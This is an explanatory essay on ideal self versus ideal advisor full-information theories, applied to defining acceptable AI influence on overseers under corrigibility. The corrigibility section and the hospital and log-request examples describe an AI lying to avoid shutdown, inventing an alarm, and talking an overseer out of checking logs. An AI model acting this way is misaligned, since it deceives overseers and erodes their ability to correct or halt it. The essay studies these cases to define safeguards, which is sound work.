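# Ideal self and ideal advisor: two ways to define an overseer's fully informed verdict on AI influence

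## The two formulations and the question about AI overseers

People often choose badly because they do not know enough. A patient might refuse a treatment because of a rumour, or an investor might buy into a firm that is about to fail, when either would have chosen differently had they known the facts. Since the nineteenth century, some moral philosophers have therefore defined what is good for a person, or what a person has reason to do, by what that person would want with full information and no errors of reasoning, rather than by what they want now. These theories are called full-information accounts. The ideal self formulation uses what the informed person would choose for themselves in their informed position, while the ideal advisor formulation uses what the informed person would want their actual, uninformed self to do.

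The same idea now appears in research on keeping AI systems under human control. An overseer is the person or group entitled to approve, correct or shut down an AI system. Overseers learn much of what they know about a system from its own reports, explanations and recommendations. A system could therefore escape control while obeying every order, by influencing which orders it is given. Forbidding this requires a standard for which influence on an overseer is acceptable, and one candidate is the verdict the overseer would reach with full information.

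### What corrigibility asks of an AI system

An AI system is corrigible if it accepts correction and shutdown by its overseer without resisting or manipulating them. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) lists four requirements for such a system. It must tolerate, and preferably assist, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off. It must not try to manipulate or deceive them. It should repair safety measures that break, or at least report the breakage. Finally, it must preserve the programmers' ability to correct it, even when it builds new systems or modifies itself.

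The ban on manipulation is needed because most goals give an agent a motive to manipulate. Soares and colleagues show this with a small model. The agent acts once, its programmers then press a shutdown button or leave it alone, and the agent acts a second time. If nobody presses the button, the agent scores by its ordinary goal. If somebody does, it shuts down and collects a fixed payoff *c*. Now give the agent a manipulative first move, which costs it an amount χ of its ordinary score but raises the chance that nobody presses from *p* to *p* + δ. Write *v* for what the agent scores, after paying that cost, if it keeps running. The manipulative move has the higher expected value whenever

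δ(*v* − *c*) > *p*χ.

Suppose that an honest report earns the agent 10 but leaves a 50% chance of shutdown, that a reassuring lie earns it 9 and cuts that chance to 10%, and that shutdown is worth nothing (*c* = 0). Honesty then has an expected value of 5, and lying 8.1. Raising *c* weakens the motive to lie, but if *c* is too large, the agent has a motive to get itself shut down, if necessary by doing harm until the programmers press the button. In this simple case, the designers can remove both motives by setting *c* equal to the most the agent could have earned by continuing to run. By the paper's own account, none of its proposals was shown to meet every desired condition.

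Soares and colleagues reject the idea that an act is manipulative whenever the agent gives something up to make shutdown less likely. An agent may take extra trouble to make sure that a new subsystem is itself corrigible, and programmers who see this may become less inclined to press the shutdown button. They have better grounds for confidence and have not been manipulated. Because honest evidence can lower the chance of shutdown just as lies can, a fall in that chance does not by itself distinguish the two.

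They also doubt that designers can solve the problem by adding a penalty for manipulation to the agent's goal. An agent that still gains from misleading people has a reason to look for ways to do so that the wording of the penalty doesn't cover. This concern applies to any definition of manipulation, including one based on full information, if designers only use it to add a penalty to a goal that still rewards misleading people. A good definition would specify what the agent should aim for, but would not by itself make the agent aim for it.

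Later definitions of corrigibility rely on a similar standard. *Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) describes an agent that follows a human overseer's instructions "without inappropriately influencing them". *Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) calls a goal corrigible if it creates no incentive to avoid "proper goal updates or shutdown". An update is presumably not proper if the system talked its overseer into it, but we would still need to define what counts as talking someone into something.

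### Influence tests and the full-information answer

An influence test is a rule that sorts an AI's effects on its overseer's decisions into acceptable and unacceptable ones. The simplest test would forbid all influence, but no system that reports to anyone could pass it, because a report has to put something first. The March 2026 revision of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) discusses the same problem in medicine. A surgeon describing an operation has to mention either its 90% survival rate or its 10% fatality rate first, and some evidence suggests that more patients choose the operation when they hear about survival. Still, the fact that some influence is unavoidable does not make all influence acceptable. The entry compares a passenger on a crowded subway car, where everyone bumps into everyone, who takes advantage of the crowding to shove a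 rival for a job out of the closing door.

Philosophers have no agreed definition of manipulation that one could borrow. Some define it as hidden influence, which leaves out the teenager who openly nags a parent for a new phone. Others define it as trickery, the planting of faulty beliefs or emotions, but this definition has trouble with peer pressure. Defining it as pressure leaves out pure misdirection. On a more recent view, manipulators interfere with people's ability to respond to their reasons. This comes closer to what matters for an overseer. The objection in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy is that philosophers distinguish many kinds of reason (objective, subjective, moral, prudential and so on), and the view is hard to evaluate until its defenders say which kind they mean.

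The informed verdict is the decision an overseer would reach or recommend with full information and no errors of reasoning. On a full-information account, influence is acceptable when it moves the overseer toward that verdict and unacceptable when it moves the overseer away from it. The philosopher Christian Tarsney has defined manipulation by AI systems in a similar way. The tone of a message does not settle whether it passes this test. A frightening description of a real danger can pass, and an accurate statistic can fail if it draws the overseer's attention away from the danger.

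### A and A+

The phrase "reach or recommend" covers two options, and the philosopher Peter Railton's labels distinguish them. In his article "Moral Realism" (1986), in a passage that *Can Railton Avoid the Conditional Fallacy?* (2007) reproduces, he starts with an actual person, A. He imagines giving A unlimited powers of thought and imagination, and full knowledge of the laws of nature and of A's own body, mind, abilities, circumstances and history. This turns A into A+, who also makes no mistakes in choosing means to ends. Philosophers call this imagined change an idealization.

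Once A+ is in place, there are two different things to ask about an option X:

- **Ideal self formulation:** X is what A should choose if A+ would choose X for A+.
- **Ideal advisor formulation:** X is what A should choose if A+ would want A to choose X, in A's actual situation and with A's actual limits.

Railton's formulation relies on the ideal self's advice. Overton (1996), reviewing an article by the philosopher Michael Smith, uses the example of a tense person whose better self would be calm to explain the difference between copying that self and taking its advice. The calm self can do things that the tense person cannot, so it is a poor model to copy. It may still give good advice if it takes the tension into account.

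Neither formulation makes A+ moral by definition. A+ is A with corrected beliefs and reasoning, and wants whatever A would want after that correction. How far A's desires might shift is disputed; Smith, as Overton reports him, expected fully rational people to converge on the same desires. If desires shift less than that, an overseer who cares about speed and little about safety may well have an informed counterpart with the same priorities. This is partly an attraction for corrigibility, since the point was to leave the overseer in charge, but it also means that an informed verdict is not guaranteed to be good.

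### An overseer at night

An AI agent is moving a hospital's patient records to a new database overnight. The only overseer on duty, A, can let the agent continue or halt it until morning. The transfer will produce errors that the overseer would have to notice in a fast-moving log and repair by hand before they spread. A does not know the database well and would miss them.

A+ knows the database completely. If A+ were in charge of the transfer, A+ would let it run, catch each error as it appeared, and have the new system ready by morning, so the informed verdict under the ideal self formulation is to continue. But A+ also knows that if A were in charge, A would miss the errors and they would corrupt the records. A+ would therefore want A to halt the transfer and wait for the day staff, and this is the informed verdict under the ideal advisor formulation.

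Suppose the agent truthfully tells A that every error this kind of transfer produces can be repaired while the transfer is running, which makes A more inclined to continue. This message passes an influence test built on the ideal self, because it moves A toward what A+ would do, but it fails a test built on the ideal advisor, because it moves A away from what A+ would want A to do. If the agent instead writes that the errors are easy to miss for someone new to the database, the message fails the first test and passes the second.

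The advisor's answer is clearly better here because A's ignorance is part of the situation in which A has to act. An overseer's ignorance can also be a reason to find something out, and A+ has no such reason because A+ already knows it. Philosophers treat this as an instance of the conditional fallacy. This does not show that the advisor's answer is better in every case, or that the two formulations often give different answers. When the overseer only has to say yes or no and nothing later depends on the overseer's skill, A+ may well choose and advise the same thing.

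### From a person's good to a message

Philosophers devised these accounts to explain a person's good and reasons for action, not to evaluate AI influence. Loeb (1995) describes full-information theories of a person's good as a way to join the intuition that a person's good must have some link to what moves that person with the intuition that motives formed with full information are better than motives formed in ignorance. Smith and others have used a similar structure for reasons for action. According to Tubert's *Sound Advice and Internal Reasons* (2016), a person has a reason to do something in given circumstances exactly when the version of that person who deliberates soundly would advise it.

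A theory of the good only has to identify the best option, but an influence test has to classify messages, and how a message leads someone to an option also matters. In the hospital case, the agent could get A to halt the transfer by inventing a fire alarm. The lie leads A to the decision that A+ would want, so the full-information test, read literally, permits it. A defender can answer that the test should also consider the overseer's beliefs, or that an overseer's informed self would object to lies as such, but either answer adds something that the theories of good and reasons did not contain.

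The AI's own ignorance also matters. Sobel (2001), in *Explanation, Internalism, and Reasons for Action*, separates claims about what a person has reason to do from claims about what it is rational for them to do. A person can say in hindsight that they had a reason they couldn't have known about at the time, because reasons may depend on facts nobody has yet discovered. Whether they acted rationally depends on the information they had or could reasonably have obtained. Full-information accounts are about reasons, so an AI that gives its overseer an honest summary of the best evidence still moves the overseer away from the informed verdict if that evidence is misleading. Few people would call that manipulation. A workable test probably has to judge the AI by its reasonable estimate of the informed verdict, since the AI has no access to A+ either.

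An overseer who decides whether to shut down a system usually decides on behalf of a hospital, a company or the public, and the decision that is best for the overseer may be bad for everyone else. Accounts of reasons therefore fit the overseer's case better than accounts of well-being, although much of the debate about idealization has been about well-being. Sobel holds that his own and Rosati's objections to full-information accounts of well-being work equally well against full-information accounts of reasons, which suggests that the older debate applies here too.

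### One label for both formulations

The word "advisor" has more than one meaning in this literature. Rosati (1995) uses "Ideal Advisor" to cover the views of Henry Sidgwick, John Rawls, Richard Brandt and Railton. As she describes these views, a person's fully informed self comes to want the actual self to pursue one life over the others. Norlin (1995), in a review of her article, describes the question behind such views as what a person's fully informed self would have that person pursue.

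Sobel credits Rosati with the term and then uses it more narrowly. He reads Sidgwick and Brandt as looking to what A+ would be moved to do, and only Railton and Smith as treating A+ as an advisor. He suggests calling the simpler kind "direct motivational accounts". Robertson (2003) calls a view of that kind "naïve subjectivism" in *Internalism, (Super)fragile Reasons, and the Conditional Fallacy*. Smith distinguishes an "example" reading from an "advice" reading, and Tubert speaks of exemplar and advisor models.

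| Author | What A+ would choose for A+ | What A+ would want A to choose |
|---|---|---|
| Smith, as Overton reports him | example | advice |
| Sobel | direct motivational account | ideal advisor account |
| Robertson | naïve subjectivism | ideal advisor account |
| Tubert | exemplar model | advisor model |
| Rosati | Ideal Advisor | Ideal Advisor |

Rosati's label appears in both columns because it covers Sidgwick and Brandt, whose views Sobel reads as the simpler kind, as well as Railton, whom Sobel reads as asking for advice. Rosati describes an informed self who wants something for the actual self, which gives the views of all four philosophers she names the form of advice. An objection to "Ideal Advisor" theories in her sense may therefore concern the informed self as such, and so apply to both formulations. An objection to ideal advisor accounts in Sobel's sense may not apply to the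 ideal self formulation.

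## 1874 to 1978: the choices of a fully informed self

The ideal self formulation is the older of the two, and a simple example shows the reasons for it. In a post on the forum LessWrong, crazy88 and a co-author imagine someone who wants to drink from a glass because they think it holds water, but it holds bleach. Drinking it would be bad for them, and they wouldn't want to if they knew what was in the glass. A theory based on their informed desires therefore gives the right answer, without relying on anyone else's opinion of what people ought to want.

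### Sidgwick, Rawls and Brandt

Sobel finds an early model of this approach in John Stuart Mill, who ranked pleasures by the preferences of people who had experienced them. Sobel credits perhaps the first explicit formulation to Henry Sidgwick, whose *The Methods of Ethics* appeared in 1874. In the passage Sobel quotes from the seventh edition, a man's overall future good is whatever he would "now desire and seek" if he accurately foresaw all the consequences of every course of action open to him and adequately realized them in imagination. The imagination condition matters because people can know a fact without being much affected by it. For example, a smoker may know the statistics on lung cancer but never have pictured being ill.

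Sidgwick wanted to explain how a person's good can differ from what they actually desire. He noted that his definition did this without any judgment of value, because its ideal element was "entirely interpretable in terms of fact, actual or hypothetical". In the bleach case, the relevant facts are what bleach does to a throat and how this person would react to knowing it.

Rawls (1999), in *A Theory of Justice*, first published in 1971, applied the idea to whole lives. He was mainly looking for the principles of justice that rational people would accept from a position of equality if each wanted to advance their own interests. This requires an account of what a person's interests are, which he gives in the chapter "Goodness as Rationality". He starts from the plan of life that a person would choose after careful reflection, knowing all the relevant facts and having reviewed what it would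 be like to carry out each plan. Something is good for the person if it is rational to want it given such a plan, and drinking the bleach would fit into almost nobody's plan.

The American philosopher Richard Brandt asked which desires are rational. In an article of 1969–70 he considered only intrinsic desires, which are desires for something for its own sake. The bleach case falls outside that subject because the thirsty person has a sensible desire for relief from thirst, but a false belief about how to get it. Brandt was concerned with desires that are themselves at fault. For example, someone who went hungry as a child might still want to hoard food for its own sake long after the danger of hunger has passed.

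Brandt thought that people could "clean up" such desires through "cognitive psychotherapy". *Rawls, Brandt, and the Definition of Rational Desires* (Shope, 1978) quotes his description from a 1972 paper. The person repeatedly brings to mind, "with full belief and maximal vividness", all the knowable facts that would tend to weaken or strengthen the desire. For Brandt, the rational desires are those that would survive this treatment. The therapist supplies no values, so Brandt, like Sidgwick, tries to correct people's desires using only facts and their own reactions to those facts.

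### Sidgwick's doubts

Sidgwick may not have accepted the definition that later writers took from him. The philosopher Robert Shaver argued in 1997 that Rawls, Brandt, Sobel and others had mistaken it for Sidgwick's final view. Immediately after giving the definition, Sidgwick objects that the calm desire for one's good on the whole is "authoritative" and carries an implicit dictate of reason to pursue that good even when another desire conflicts. On this view, only desires "in harmony with reason" determine a person's good, which brings back the dictate of reason that the definition had left out.

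Shaver traces the objection to weakness of will. A man may know exactly how another drink will make him feel tomorrow, picture it vividly, and have the drink anyway. Since full information does not rule this out, what an informed person does may be neither rational nor good for them.

In a reply to Shaver, Sobel (1997) accepts that an informed person could be weak of will but denies that this harms the full-information account. Weak-willed people fail to choose the option they know, or think they know, is best. Their choice is at fault, but the account relies on the informed person's desires. A drinker may prefer to stop even as he pours, and that preference is still a good guide to what is good for him. This answer would fail if people's choices determined their preferences, but Sobel notes that this view of preference is unpopular.

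Sobel also considers whether Sidgwick was instead worried that a person's most intense desire may differ from their calm and lasting one. In that case, he suggests, the account could use only informed desires that stay stable over time. He concludes that if Shaver has identified Sidgwick's reason correctly, Sidgwick gave up the account without adequate grounds.

Sobel's reply seems right for a theory of a person's good. It works less well for an influence test, because an informed verdict is a decision, and a weak-willed overseer could make the wrong decision even knowing all the facts. A test based on the ideal self therefore has to use what A+ would prefer, or specify that A+ acts on A+'s preferences. Railton's A+, who makes no mistakes in choosing means to ends, arguably already does.

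### The conditional fallacy

Even if A+ has no weaknesses, the ideal self formulation still gives wrong answers in some cases, because A+ is so much better placed than A. Shope (1978) named the underlying mistake in *The Conditional Fallacy in Contemporary Philosophy*. He thought that many philosophers had made it and that nobody had yet described it clearly. Most of his examples came from the theory of knowledge, including work by Roderick Chisholm and Gilbert Harman, but he also found the mistake in ethics, in Rawls's definition of "good".

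The fallacy affects definitions with a particular structure. Suikkanen, in *Contractualism and the conditional fallacy*, credits Shope with the discovery and sets out the structure in a general form:

X is F if and only if, and just because, X would be G if X were in circumstances C.

Here F is a property that X actually has or lacks, while C may never occur. To apply the definition, we imagine X in C and check whether X is then G. But putting X in C may change X. If it changes something that F depends on, we learn about the changed X and can't conclude anything about X as it actually is.

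Suikkanen's first example is a definition of colour, on which a thing is red if it would look red to normal observers in standard conditions. He applies it to a shy chameleon, an example he borrows from the philosopher Mark Johnston. The chameleon is green while unobserved but turns red whenever people look at it. Since it would look red to anyone who looked, the definition implies that it is red even while unobserved, which is false. The definition fails because looking at the chameleon changes the colour that the definition was supposed to capture.

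In the ideal self formulation, F is being good for A, C is having full information, and G is being what A would then want or choose. Rawls's definition has the same structure, because it depends on the plan a person would choose if she had all the relevant facts. A twenty-year-old student who does not know which career would suit her does well to try several before settling. If she had all the facts, however, she would choose a plan that went straight to the best career and left no time for trying others. Rawls could avoid this result by having the informed person choose a plan for someone who must carry it out without the facts. But then she would be planning for her uninformed self, which is close to giving advice.

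Shope makes a related objection to Brandt by comparing desires to beliefs. A belief can begin in prejudice and become rational later, when evidence supports it, and Shope complains that Brandt overlooks the same possibility for desires. Brandt asks how strongly the facts would influence a desire during cognitive psychotherapy, while Shope emphasizes how little they influence it in the actual situation. Suppose a man wants to be alone, for its own sake, only because he wrongly believes that everybody dislikes him. Therapy would remove the false belief, but it might also make vivid to him how much he values quiet, so that the desire survived on a new basis. In that case, Brandt's test counts the desire as rational today, even though it rests entirely on a mistake until therapy gives it another basis.

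Shope concludes that both definitions are unsatisfactory, mainly because they rely on what would happen under some condition. He finds an alternative without such conditionals attractive, but it raises so many further problems that he gives up on defining rational desires for the time being. He is left saying only that rational desires are those that manifest rationality, or at least do not conflict with it. He admits that this is rather unilluminating, and it would not help sort an AI's messages to its overseer.

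### Film times and fine wine

Two everyday cases show the ideal self formulation going wrong in opposite directions. crazy88 and their co-author use the film case, in which A wants to see a film this evening but doesn't know when it starts. Looking up the time is obviously worthwhile for A. A+, who has full information, already knows that the film starts at a quarter past eight, so A+ has no desire to look it up and would just leave for the cinema on time. If A's good is what A+ would choose for A+, then looking up the time is not good for A.

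One might answer that A+ and A still want the same thing, which is to see the film, and that looking up the time is good for A as a means to it. This works when information is useful only for getting something else. However, as Sobel points out, gaining information can sometimes be in a person's interest for its own sake. A woman who has wondered for years why her grandparents emigrated may gain a good deal by finding out, even if nothing else in her life changes. Her informed self knows the answer and has no wish to find it out, and there is no further goal shared by both from which we could derive the value of her discovery. (Sobel later called reasons that disappear in this way "fragile".)

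Because of this problem, a system could pass an influence test by keeping its overseer ignorant. Suppose an overseer doubts a system's explanation of a failed safety check and is about to ask for the full logs. A+ would not ask for them, because A+ already knows what they contain. If the standard is what A+ would choose for A+, a system that talks the overseer out of asking has moved the overseer toward the informed verdict, so it passes the test.

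The wine case, which Sobel takes from the philosopher James Griffin, involves a desire that A+ has and A lacks. A enjoys wine but cannot tell an expensive, complex bottle from a cheap one. A+ knows what every wine tastes like to someone who can appreciate it, and so no doubt has a refined palate. A+ may therefore strongly prefer the expensive bottle. If so, the ideal self formulation implies that the expensive bottle is much better for A. But the two taste the same to A, so A would do better to buy the cheap one and spend the difference on something else.

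Sobel's example assumes that A+ prefers the expensive wine only for its taste. If A+ preferred it because the cheap wine contained something harmful, the preference would be a good guide for A too, just as in the bleach case. Pointing out that A could learn to appreciate fine wine doesn't help much. That might be a reason for A to take a tasting course, but it would not make tonight's expensive bottle any better for A, who has not taken one.

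### What the idealization changes

Idealizing a person can change their abilities as well as their needs and tastes. Suikkanen also discusses a squash player who, after losing a match, cannot shake his opponent's hand without flying into a rage and hitting her. A fully rational version of him would stay calm, so he would want to shake hands and could do so safely. The actual player should leave the court instead. Similarly, the hospital overseer could not spot errors that A+ would have caught.

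| Case | What the idealization changes | What A+ would choose for A+ | What is best for A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bleach | a belief about the glass | leave the glass alone | leave the glass alone |
| Film times | the need to find out | go at the right time | look up the time |
| Fine wine | the palate | buy the expensive bottle | buy the cheap bottle |
| Squash match | self-control | shake hands | leave the court |

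A+ has better information or better control than A in all four cases, but the right answer depends on what has changed only in the last three. Bleach harms A and A+ alike, whatever either believes about the glass. But the right way to get to a film depends on whether one knows when it starts, and the better bottle depends on what one can taste. The ideal self formulation therefore fails when turning A into A+ changes the needs, tastes or abilities that the answer depends on. Sobel thinks the process turns people into "such different creatures" that it would be surprising if the same things were good for both A and A+.

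Groups raise the same difficulty. The philosopher Nicholas Southwood has proposed that an act is wrong if it breaks the code that people would agree to live by if they all deliberated perfectly. Suikkanen objects that such people would never settle a disagreement by force, and would know this about each other. A rule against coercion would not change their behavior and would only make their code longer and harder to teach, so they would probably leave it out, although actual people badly need one. Similarly, if the members of a board overseeing an AI system never misread a report, they would have no use for a rule that two of them must check each one, and might well drop it.

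Suikkanen describes, without assessing them, two attempts by philosophers to repair the general structure that leads to the fallacy. David Lewis tied such conditionals more carefully to times and required that the causal basis of the property in question stay the same in the imagined circumstances. Something like this might handle the wine case, since one could inform A about the bottles without changing A's palate. It is hard to see how it could handle the film case, where looking up the time is worthwhile because A doesn't know it, and full information would remove that ignorance.

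Crispin Wright's approach applies the definition only when the circumstances C actually hold. The shy chameleon is then not a counterexample while nobody is looking at it, because the definition doesn't cover that case. But the same restriction would limit a definition of a person's good to people who are fully informed, and no actual overseer is. In 1986 Railton changed the definition so that A+ is still fully informed, but A's good depends on what A+ would want A to do. Michael Smith later made the same change for reasons for action.

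## 1986 to 1995: from the informed self's choices to its advice

Railton (1986), in *Moral Realism*, wanted to show that moral facts could be ordinary facts about the natural world, but he started with the simpler matter of what is good for one particular person. He thought a person's desires are a little like tastes. Sugar tastes sweet to someone because of facts about sugar, the person's tongue and the conditions in which they eat it. Similarly, someone wants a thing because of facts about the thing, the person and the surroundings. Railton calls these facts the "reduction basis" of the desire. Like Sidgwick, he did not think actual desires could define a person's good, because they so often come from ignorance or confusion. But he asked the informed self a different question than Sidgwick had.

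### Railton's procedure

Railton imagines giving a person, A, full information and removing any faults in how A chooses means to ends. He calls the result A+. He then asks what A+ would want A to want, or more generally to seek, if A+ were in A's actual condition and circumstances.

A+ ranks the things A might seek, and A's actual wants may match that ranking well or badly. Several options may be equally good, which Railton does not see as a problem. He sums up a person's good as, roughly, "what he would want himself to seek if he knew what he were doing".

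The question is the new part, and Railton defends it in a note. A+ wants no more information for himself, but he might well want to look for some if he were back in A's place. The question deals with the film case because A+ would want A to look up the starting time, and with the wine case because A+ can take into account that A would taste no difference.

In the same note, Railton admits that A+ may be psychologically unable to set his own desires aside while he considers what to want in A's place. Someone with A+'s palate, for instance, might find it hard to believe that a cheap bottle is good enough for anybody. Railton compares this with ordinary research on preferences, where asking people to reflect on what they prefer can change what they report. He treats it as a measurement problem that calls for caution but doesn't justify scepticism about people's interests. Asking A+ for advice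 stops his needs from replacing A's, but his desires can still influence the advice.

### Lonnie and the milk

Railton's example is a traveller called Lonnie, who feels miserable in a foreign country. He wants to settle his stomach and craves something familiar, a tall glass of milk. His informed self, Lonnie-Plus, knows that Lonnie is dehydrated as well as homesick. Dehydration is common among tourists, who often cannot recognise it from how they feel. Milk is hard to digest, so it would upset Lonnie's stomach further and make the dehydration worse. Plenty of clear fluids would soon help, and even ease his homesickness.

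Lonnie-Plus also knows how unpleasant Lonnie would find clear fluids and what would happen if Lonnie went without them. Given all this, Lonnie-Plus would want to drink them if he were in Lonnie's place, or at least to act in a way that would satisfy a desire for them. Clear fluids are therefore good for Lonnie, although Lonnie wants milk.

The story shows why information matters, but the two formulations barely differ in this case. A fully informed man in the same dehydrated body would drink the fluids he advises Lonnie to drink. The formulations give different verdicts if we add a pharmacist in the hotel lobby who could tell Lonnie what is wrong with him. Lonnie-Plus would have no reason to ask the pharmacist, because he already knows, but he would want Lonnie to ask.

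Railton contrasts Lonnie with Tad, a traveller in the same condition who wants clear fluids and drinks them. Tad perks up while Lonnie stays listless, and Railton says this is because Tad's wants better reflect his interests. Tad may know about dehydration or just be lucky. Lonnie would not recover by convincing himself that milk was good for him. What is good for a person can therefore affect how their life goes even if nobody knows what it is.

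For this reason, Railton holds that clear fluids are good for Lonnie because of facts about his body, his tastes and the drinks available, not because Lonnie-Plus would want them. Lonnie-Plus's wants reflect those facts. Railton compares this to a fully informed physicist who judges that a uranium sample has a one-in-five chance of decaying at a certain rate. The physicist's judgment reflects the objective chance and does not determine it.

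Railton suggests that a general theory of how desires vary with beliefs would let us work out A's interests from facts about A, without mentioning A+. This would be useful for an influence test, because an AI system cannot consult A+ but may be able to learn a good deal about what its overseer knows and can do. Railton doesn't claim to have such a theory. He also considers working towards A+ through a series of small changes in A's beliefs, but admits that this relies on a big "if", namely that the order of the changes doesn't affect the result.

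Railton gives a psychological reason for A to care what A+ would want. Someone who wants a thing may suspect that they are captivated by a few of its attractive features. They would worry less if they learned that their informed self would want them to want it, and more if they learned the opposite. Logic does not require this reaction, and the desire may persist even after an unfavourable discovery, but most people would count that discovery against acting on the desire. Railton adds in "Facts and Values" (also 1986, quoted by Sobel) that the advice comes from someone with "the deepest sort of identification with one's fate". A+ starts out as A, unlike a doctor or a salesman, who may have their own interests to serve.

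### Lewis on desiring to desire

Railton's phrase "want to want" resembles an idea in the work of the philosopher David Lewis. Smith, Lewis and Johnston (1989), *Dispositional Theories of Value*, collects three papers, one by each philosopher, on the idea that value depends on what people are disposed to favour under suitable conditions. The three had discussed it so extensively that they sometimes could no longer tell who had begun which idea. Michael Smith's paper was about what makes an act right, while Lewis's was about what it is for anything to be a value. Lewis (2009), *Dispositional theories of value*, a reprint of his paper, defines a value as something of the appropriate category that we would be disposed, under ideal conditions, to value.

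This leaves open what valuing is and which conditions are ideal. Lewis held that to value something is to desire to desire it. A smoker who craves a cigarette but wishes he did not crave one desires the cigarette without valuing it. For Lewis, conditions are ideal when a person has the fullest possible imaginative acquaintance with the thing in question, which means picturing vividly and in detail what it would be like.

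Lewis's account is closer to the ideal self formulation, though it is easy to confuse with Railton's because both involve a desire about a desire. In Railton's account, A+ has a desire about what A should want in A's circumstances. In Lewis's, a person under ideal conditions has a desire about their own desires, and the definition does not mention a less well acquainted self whom this person is advising. Lewis's account would be close to Railton's if it instead asked what the well-acquainted person would desire to desire once back in ordinary conditions.

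Lewis's idealization is milder than Railton's, however, and leaves less room for the conditional fallacy. A person can imagine every detail of an evening at the cinema without learning when the film starts, so they would still need to look up the time. The wine example may still be a problem, if nobody can properly imagine a fine wine without acquiring a taste for it. The mildness is also a weakness for an overseer, because the hospital overseer could picture a morning of corrupted patient records as vividly as possible and still not know whether continuing the transfer would lead to one.

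### Smith's two worlds

Smith's version concerns reasons for action. In a passage that Sobel quotes from *The Moral Problem* (1994), he distinguishes two possible worlds. The "evaluated" world contains the person as they actually are, and the "evaluating" world contains the same person made fully rational. What it is desirable for the person to do in the evaluated world depends on what their fully rational self would want them to do there.

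In the hospital case, the overseer in the evaluated world would miss the errors, and the overseer in the evaluating world would catch them. On the ideal self formulation, the second overseer wants to let the transfer run in the evaluating world, whereas on Smith's, the second overseer wants the first to halt it in the evaluated world.

This settles what A+'s desires should be about but leaves open how A+ should differ from A. As Sobel points out, one can accept that A+ should be an advisor without agreeing with Railton or Smith about what ideally sound deliberation involves. Railton and Smith also disagree with each other about this. Railton corrects A's information and A's choice of means. In *Ethics and the A Priori* (2004), Smith requires A+'s desires to conform to all the principles of reason that govern them, which among other things makes them as coherent as possible.

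Overton explains that a person might find that adding one general desire would unify and justify many of their specific ones, and it would then be rational to add it. Repeating the process could create many new desires and destroy many old ones. Smith believes that if there are reasons for action at all, everyone who completed the process would end up with the same desires. Otherwise, he argues, what an idealized person wants would be too arbitrary to justify anything. He allows that people might not converge, in which case nobody has reasons for action. Overton doubts that reasons require convergence, and sees no obvious reason why the process could not leave some of a person's arbitrary desires untouched.

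An influence test would differ greatly depending on whether it used Railton's A+ or Smith's. With Railton's, an overseer can keep unusual priorities that survive full information. With Smith's, all overseers' advisors have the same desires, so the test could approve of an AI system that moved an overseer away from priorities that no fact had discredited. Railton's version therefore seems to fit corrigibility better, though the advice structure works with either.

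### The squash player

Smith argues for advice with the example of the squash player, which he adapted from the philosopher Gary Watson. As Tubert retells it, the player is so angry after a humiliating defeat that she wants to smash her opponent in the face with her racquet, while her fully rational self would walk over and shake hands.

On the example model, Smith's name for the ideal self formulation, the actual player therefore has a reason to walk over and shake hands. But once she is within reach, she will be unable to resist hitting her opponent instead, so walking over is worse than doing nothing.

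On the advice model, the rational self considers what the actual player would do. Walking over would end in an assault, while leaving the court would at worst be rude, so the rational self would want the actual player to leave and calm down. In a passage that Tubert quotes, Philip Pettit and Smith conclude that the player "has no reason at all to walk over and shake her opponent's hand".

"No reason at all" may be too strong, since her rational self could still think it a pity to miss the handshake. It can also seem wrong for a bad temper to excuse someone from an ordinary courtesy, though the advice is only about what to do now, and the same advisor might well want her to apologize the next day and learn to lose more calmly. Johnson (1997) argues in *Reasons and Advice for the Practically Rational* that the example model can easily accommodate Smith's criticisms. He adds that Smith's model,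 so far as it connects reasons to advice, does not capture the required link between reasons and motivation at all.

The case is harder if the player could control herself but would not. Smith and the philosopher Jeanette Kennett distinguish weakness of will from compulsion. Weak-willed people have the capacity to bring their motives into line with what they believe they have reason to do, but fail to use it. In Tubert's version of the advice model, the advisor counts what a person is capable of doing as part of her circumstances. If the advisor holds only those capacities fixed, a weak-willed player may still have a reason to walk over, because she is capable of shaking hands. An advisor who goes by what the player would actually do will still want her to leave.

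The same problem arises with overseers. Suppose the hospital overseer could learn to spot the errors by reading a long manual, but would skim it and miss them. An advisor who considers only what the overseer can do might recommend reading the manual and continuing, while one who predicts what the overseer will do would recommend halting. Relying on the prediction is safer for the records, but it makes the test depend on how careless the overseer is likely to be. An AI system that expected carelessness everywhere could use this to justify steering its overseer away from any difficult decision.

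The advisor also has to decide which of A's desires to treat as fixed. Tubert proposes holding fixed the desires that do not rest on other desires. In the bleach case, the advisor would keep the thirsty person's desire for relief and drop the desire to drink from this glass, which depends on a false belief. Holding a desire fixed does not commit the advisor to satisfying it. The squash player's advisor takes her rage into account because of what it would make her do, but need not want her to act on it.

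Smith has his own explanation of why the player might listen. If she believes that her fully rational self would want her to leave the court, but has no desire to leave, acquiring that desire would make her beliefs and desires more coherent, and rational people have some capacity to move toward coherence. Railton relied on how people tend to react when they learn what their informed selves would want. Smith thinks rationality requires this reaction, although an angry person may fail to have it.

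### What A+ wants A to want, do or have

"Advice" can mean several things. Railton asks what A+ would want A to want, or more generally to seek, and Smith asks what A+ would want A to do. Sobel suggests it may be better to ask what kind of life A+ would want A to have. These often go together, as when Lonnie-Plus wants Lonnie to want clear fluids, to drink them and to have the relief they bring.

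Sobel suggests this because people sometimes get what is best for them only by aiming at something else. For example, a man lies awake, and the harder he tries to sleep, the more awake he becomes. A+ knows that if he tried to stay up and finish his novel instead, he would be asleep within ten minutes. A+ wants him to get a night's sleep, and therefore wants him to pick up the novel and to want to stay awake.

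If A's good is whatever A+ would want A to want, then staying awake is good for this man, which is plainly wrong. Railton's distinction between things that are good in themselves and things that are good because they serve other interests does not help, because staying awake is not even a means to sleep. The man benefits from wanting to stay awake, and would lose the benefit if he stayed awake. The account gives the right answer, sleep, if A's good is instead whatever A+ would want A to have.

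To define a person's reasons for action, it makes more sense to ask what A+ would want A to do. The man has a reason to pick up the novel, even though he does not know why it would help. A theory of a person's good and a theory of their reasons can therefore use the same advisor, but each requires a different question.

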